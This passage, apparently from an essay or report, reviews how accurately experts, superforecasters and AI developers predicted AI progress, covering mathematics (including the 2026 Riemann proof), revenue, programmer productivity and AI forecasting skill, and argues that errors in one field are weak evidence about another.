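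Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close.

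### The weeks before the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. In November 2025 a small group of volunteers on the forecasting site Metaculus expected a solution in 2059. On a separate Metaculus question, the forecast was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had moved to 2035 by the week before the proof. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters don't update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026. In October the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

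People with strong forecasting records were surprised too. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, although OpenAI had solved one in September.

The expert panel also expected slower progress than occurred, though it was less clearly wrong. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes the panel as more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% each year for 15 years, and it happened within about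 a year.

### Do people underestimate AI at mathematics and overestimate it at work?

Mathematics fits this pattern best. Superforecasters, specialists, Tao and even the developers underestimated AI's progress in the subject, sometimes by decades. Benchmarks in general fit less well, since the forecasts for 2025 were often close and the programming forecast was too high. Many of those forecasters also had the advantage of knowing about o3, which raised the top FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open.

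Revenue forecasts don't fit this pattern. The 421 forecasters were optimistic about AI, but their revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. But even tripling $6.4 billion, as the more optimistic forecasters might have done, gives only $19.2 billion. Cotra's forecast for 2025 was also too low, at $17 billion. She expected $110 billion for December 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone were already earning at about that rate in the autumn.

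Most overestimates concern AI's effects at work. Musk, Altman and Amodei were too optimistic about 2025. For its first trial with expert programmers, METR asked outside specialists to predict how AI would change the time per task. Economists expected a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers expected 38%, but the programmers took 19% longer with AI. Revenue can rise sharply even when productivity gains disappoint, because it measures what customers pay for AI, not how much more they produce with it.

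AI has also become much better at forecasting, and the economist Tyler Cowen predicted this progress much more accurately than the statistician Nate Silver. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a podcast in which Silver thought AI would need 10–15 years to match top human forecasters, while Cowen expected one or two. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found results consistent with a tie between AI and top human forecasters. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) found that in another contest, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to be significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

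### Why past errors are a poor guide to the next forecast

Whether a forecaster was right may depend on when the question closed. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked Metaculus forecasters whether this would happen before July 2025. The median forecast among 73 people was 1%, and the doubters were right. Anyone who kept answering no would have been wrong 14 months later.

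Forecasters also adjust after their mistakes, and may then err in the other direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) found that well-known forecasters generally moved their AGI dates closer in 2023–2024 and further away in 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it closer again. After the Riemann proof, one prediction market's implied chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz called that an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low.

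Accuracy over a few years may not carry over to longer forecasts either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their views on the risks from AI and other threats by 2100. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. Both rules work well until a trend changes, as METR's did shortly before Cotra made her forecast.

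A forecasting error in one field is weak evidence about forecasts in another. Someone whose forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was 30 years too late has good reason to expect more surprises in mathematics. That mistake doesn't justify bringing forward a forecast about office jobs, where developers' recent errors have mostly been to predict change too early.
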